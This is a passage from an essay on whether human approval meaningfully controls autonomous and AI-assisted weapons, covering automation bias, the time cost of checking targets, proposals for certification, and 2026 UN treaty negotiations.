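Heller doubts that people can meet these conditions. Research on automation has found that people tend to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, especially under time pressure. This happens to both experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams, and warning them that the computer may be wrong doesn't prevent it. People also become less watchful as the machine becomes more reliable, or when they have several tasks at once, as anyone supervising a swarm of drones would.

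People can also trust a machine too little, so requiring human approval could make a good machine's decisions worse. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's operators ignored information from their combat system that the plane was climbing rather than descending.

Shany and Shereshevsky describe more mixed evidence. In one experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, members of the public trusted people more than AI when both were highly trained, but trusted AI more when both were less trained. Participants more familiar with AI relied on it more. In another study, by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI rather than a person had analysed the intelligence. Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that nobody has studied deference to military AI thoroughly. The results so far suggest that deference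 depends on the task and the person, so an army would need to test its own officers with its own software.

Human approval helps only if the person knows something the machine doesn't. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrongly. An officer with a separate source of information might reject six of the ten mistakes and five of the 90 correct proposals. An officer who sees only the software's summary can't tell which proposals are wrong. If he rejects ten at random, he will stop one mistake and nine lawful attacks on average. Both officers could truthfully report that a human had approved every strike, so such a report doesn't show whether the approval helped.

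Checking also takes time. Israeli officers said they often spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggested targets. At that rate, 100 checks take about 33 minutes, but at ten minutes each they take almost 17 hours. An army that bought the software to attack faster will be reluctant to allow ten minutes per target.

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument implies that approval makes a moral difference even when officers usually defer to the software, because an officer can still refuse and deferring is a choice. But this sets a low standard. An officer with 20 seconds and a name on a screen has no chance to notice that a man is holding up his trousers, so his formal freedom to refuse may satisfy the principle without sparing anyone.

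Heller would replace human control with "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before the fighting, people would establish that a class of targets is lawful and that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They would make these judgments without the time pressure and danger of combat.

Calm doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. The academics who judged the attack on a headquarters weren't in combat either, and they still disagreed. Certification also can't catch later changes, such as a family moving into an abandoned building. An army should certify every autonomous weapon and also require a person's approval whenever that person has the time and information to find something the weapon could have missed. Phalanx, which can't wait for approval, would have to rely on certification.

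### Where governments stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a report containing "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners wanted states to use it as the basis for negotiating a treaty within a year. The report was weaker than its draft. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

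The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Løvold, who works for an organisation that favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

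Løvold describes how the text changed during the last night. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. Løvold is more pessimistic, because Russia and the United States will each still be able to block one at the end of the two years.

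Russia was the main obstacle in November, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russians had stalled deliberately while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. The United States still opposed a binding treaty, and it has long maintained that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons. It also told the conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over these weapons.

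The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. More than 100 states wanted new law, and China and Ukraine were among those that supported or were open to a protocol. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto, had backed a call for negotiations. Supporters could therefore negotiate a treaty outside the convention, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

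The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would address much of the objection from Skerker and colleagues, because no machine would be allowed to choose an enemy soldier to kill. But it would not settle how a weapon may treat bystanders, since a weapon that attacked only radars could still have to choose between endangering the farmer and endangering the nurse.

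American policy allows more delegation to machines, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The president has since ordered an update to the directive.

Some AI developers have set their own limits. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying they were not yet reliable enough. That objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. Its rival OpenAI then announced an agreement with the Pentagon that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. How much the agreement restricts the Pentagon depends largely on that policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.
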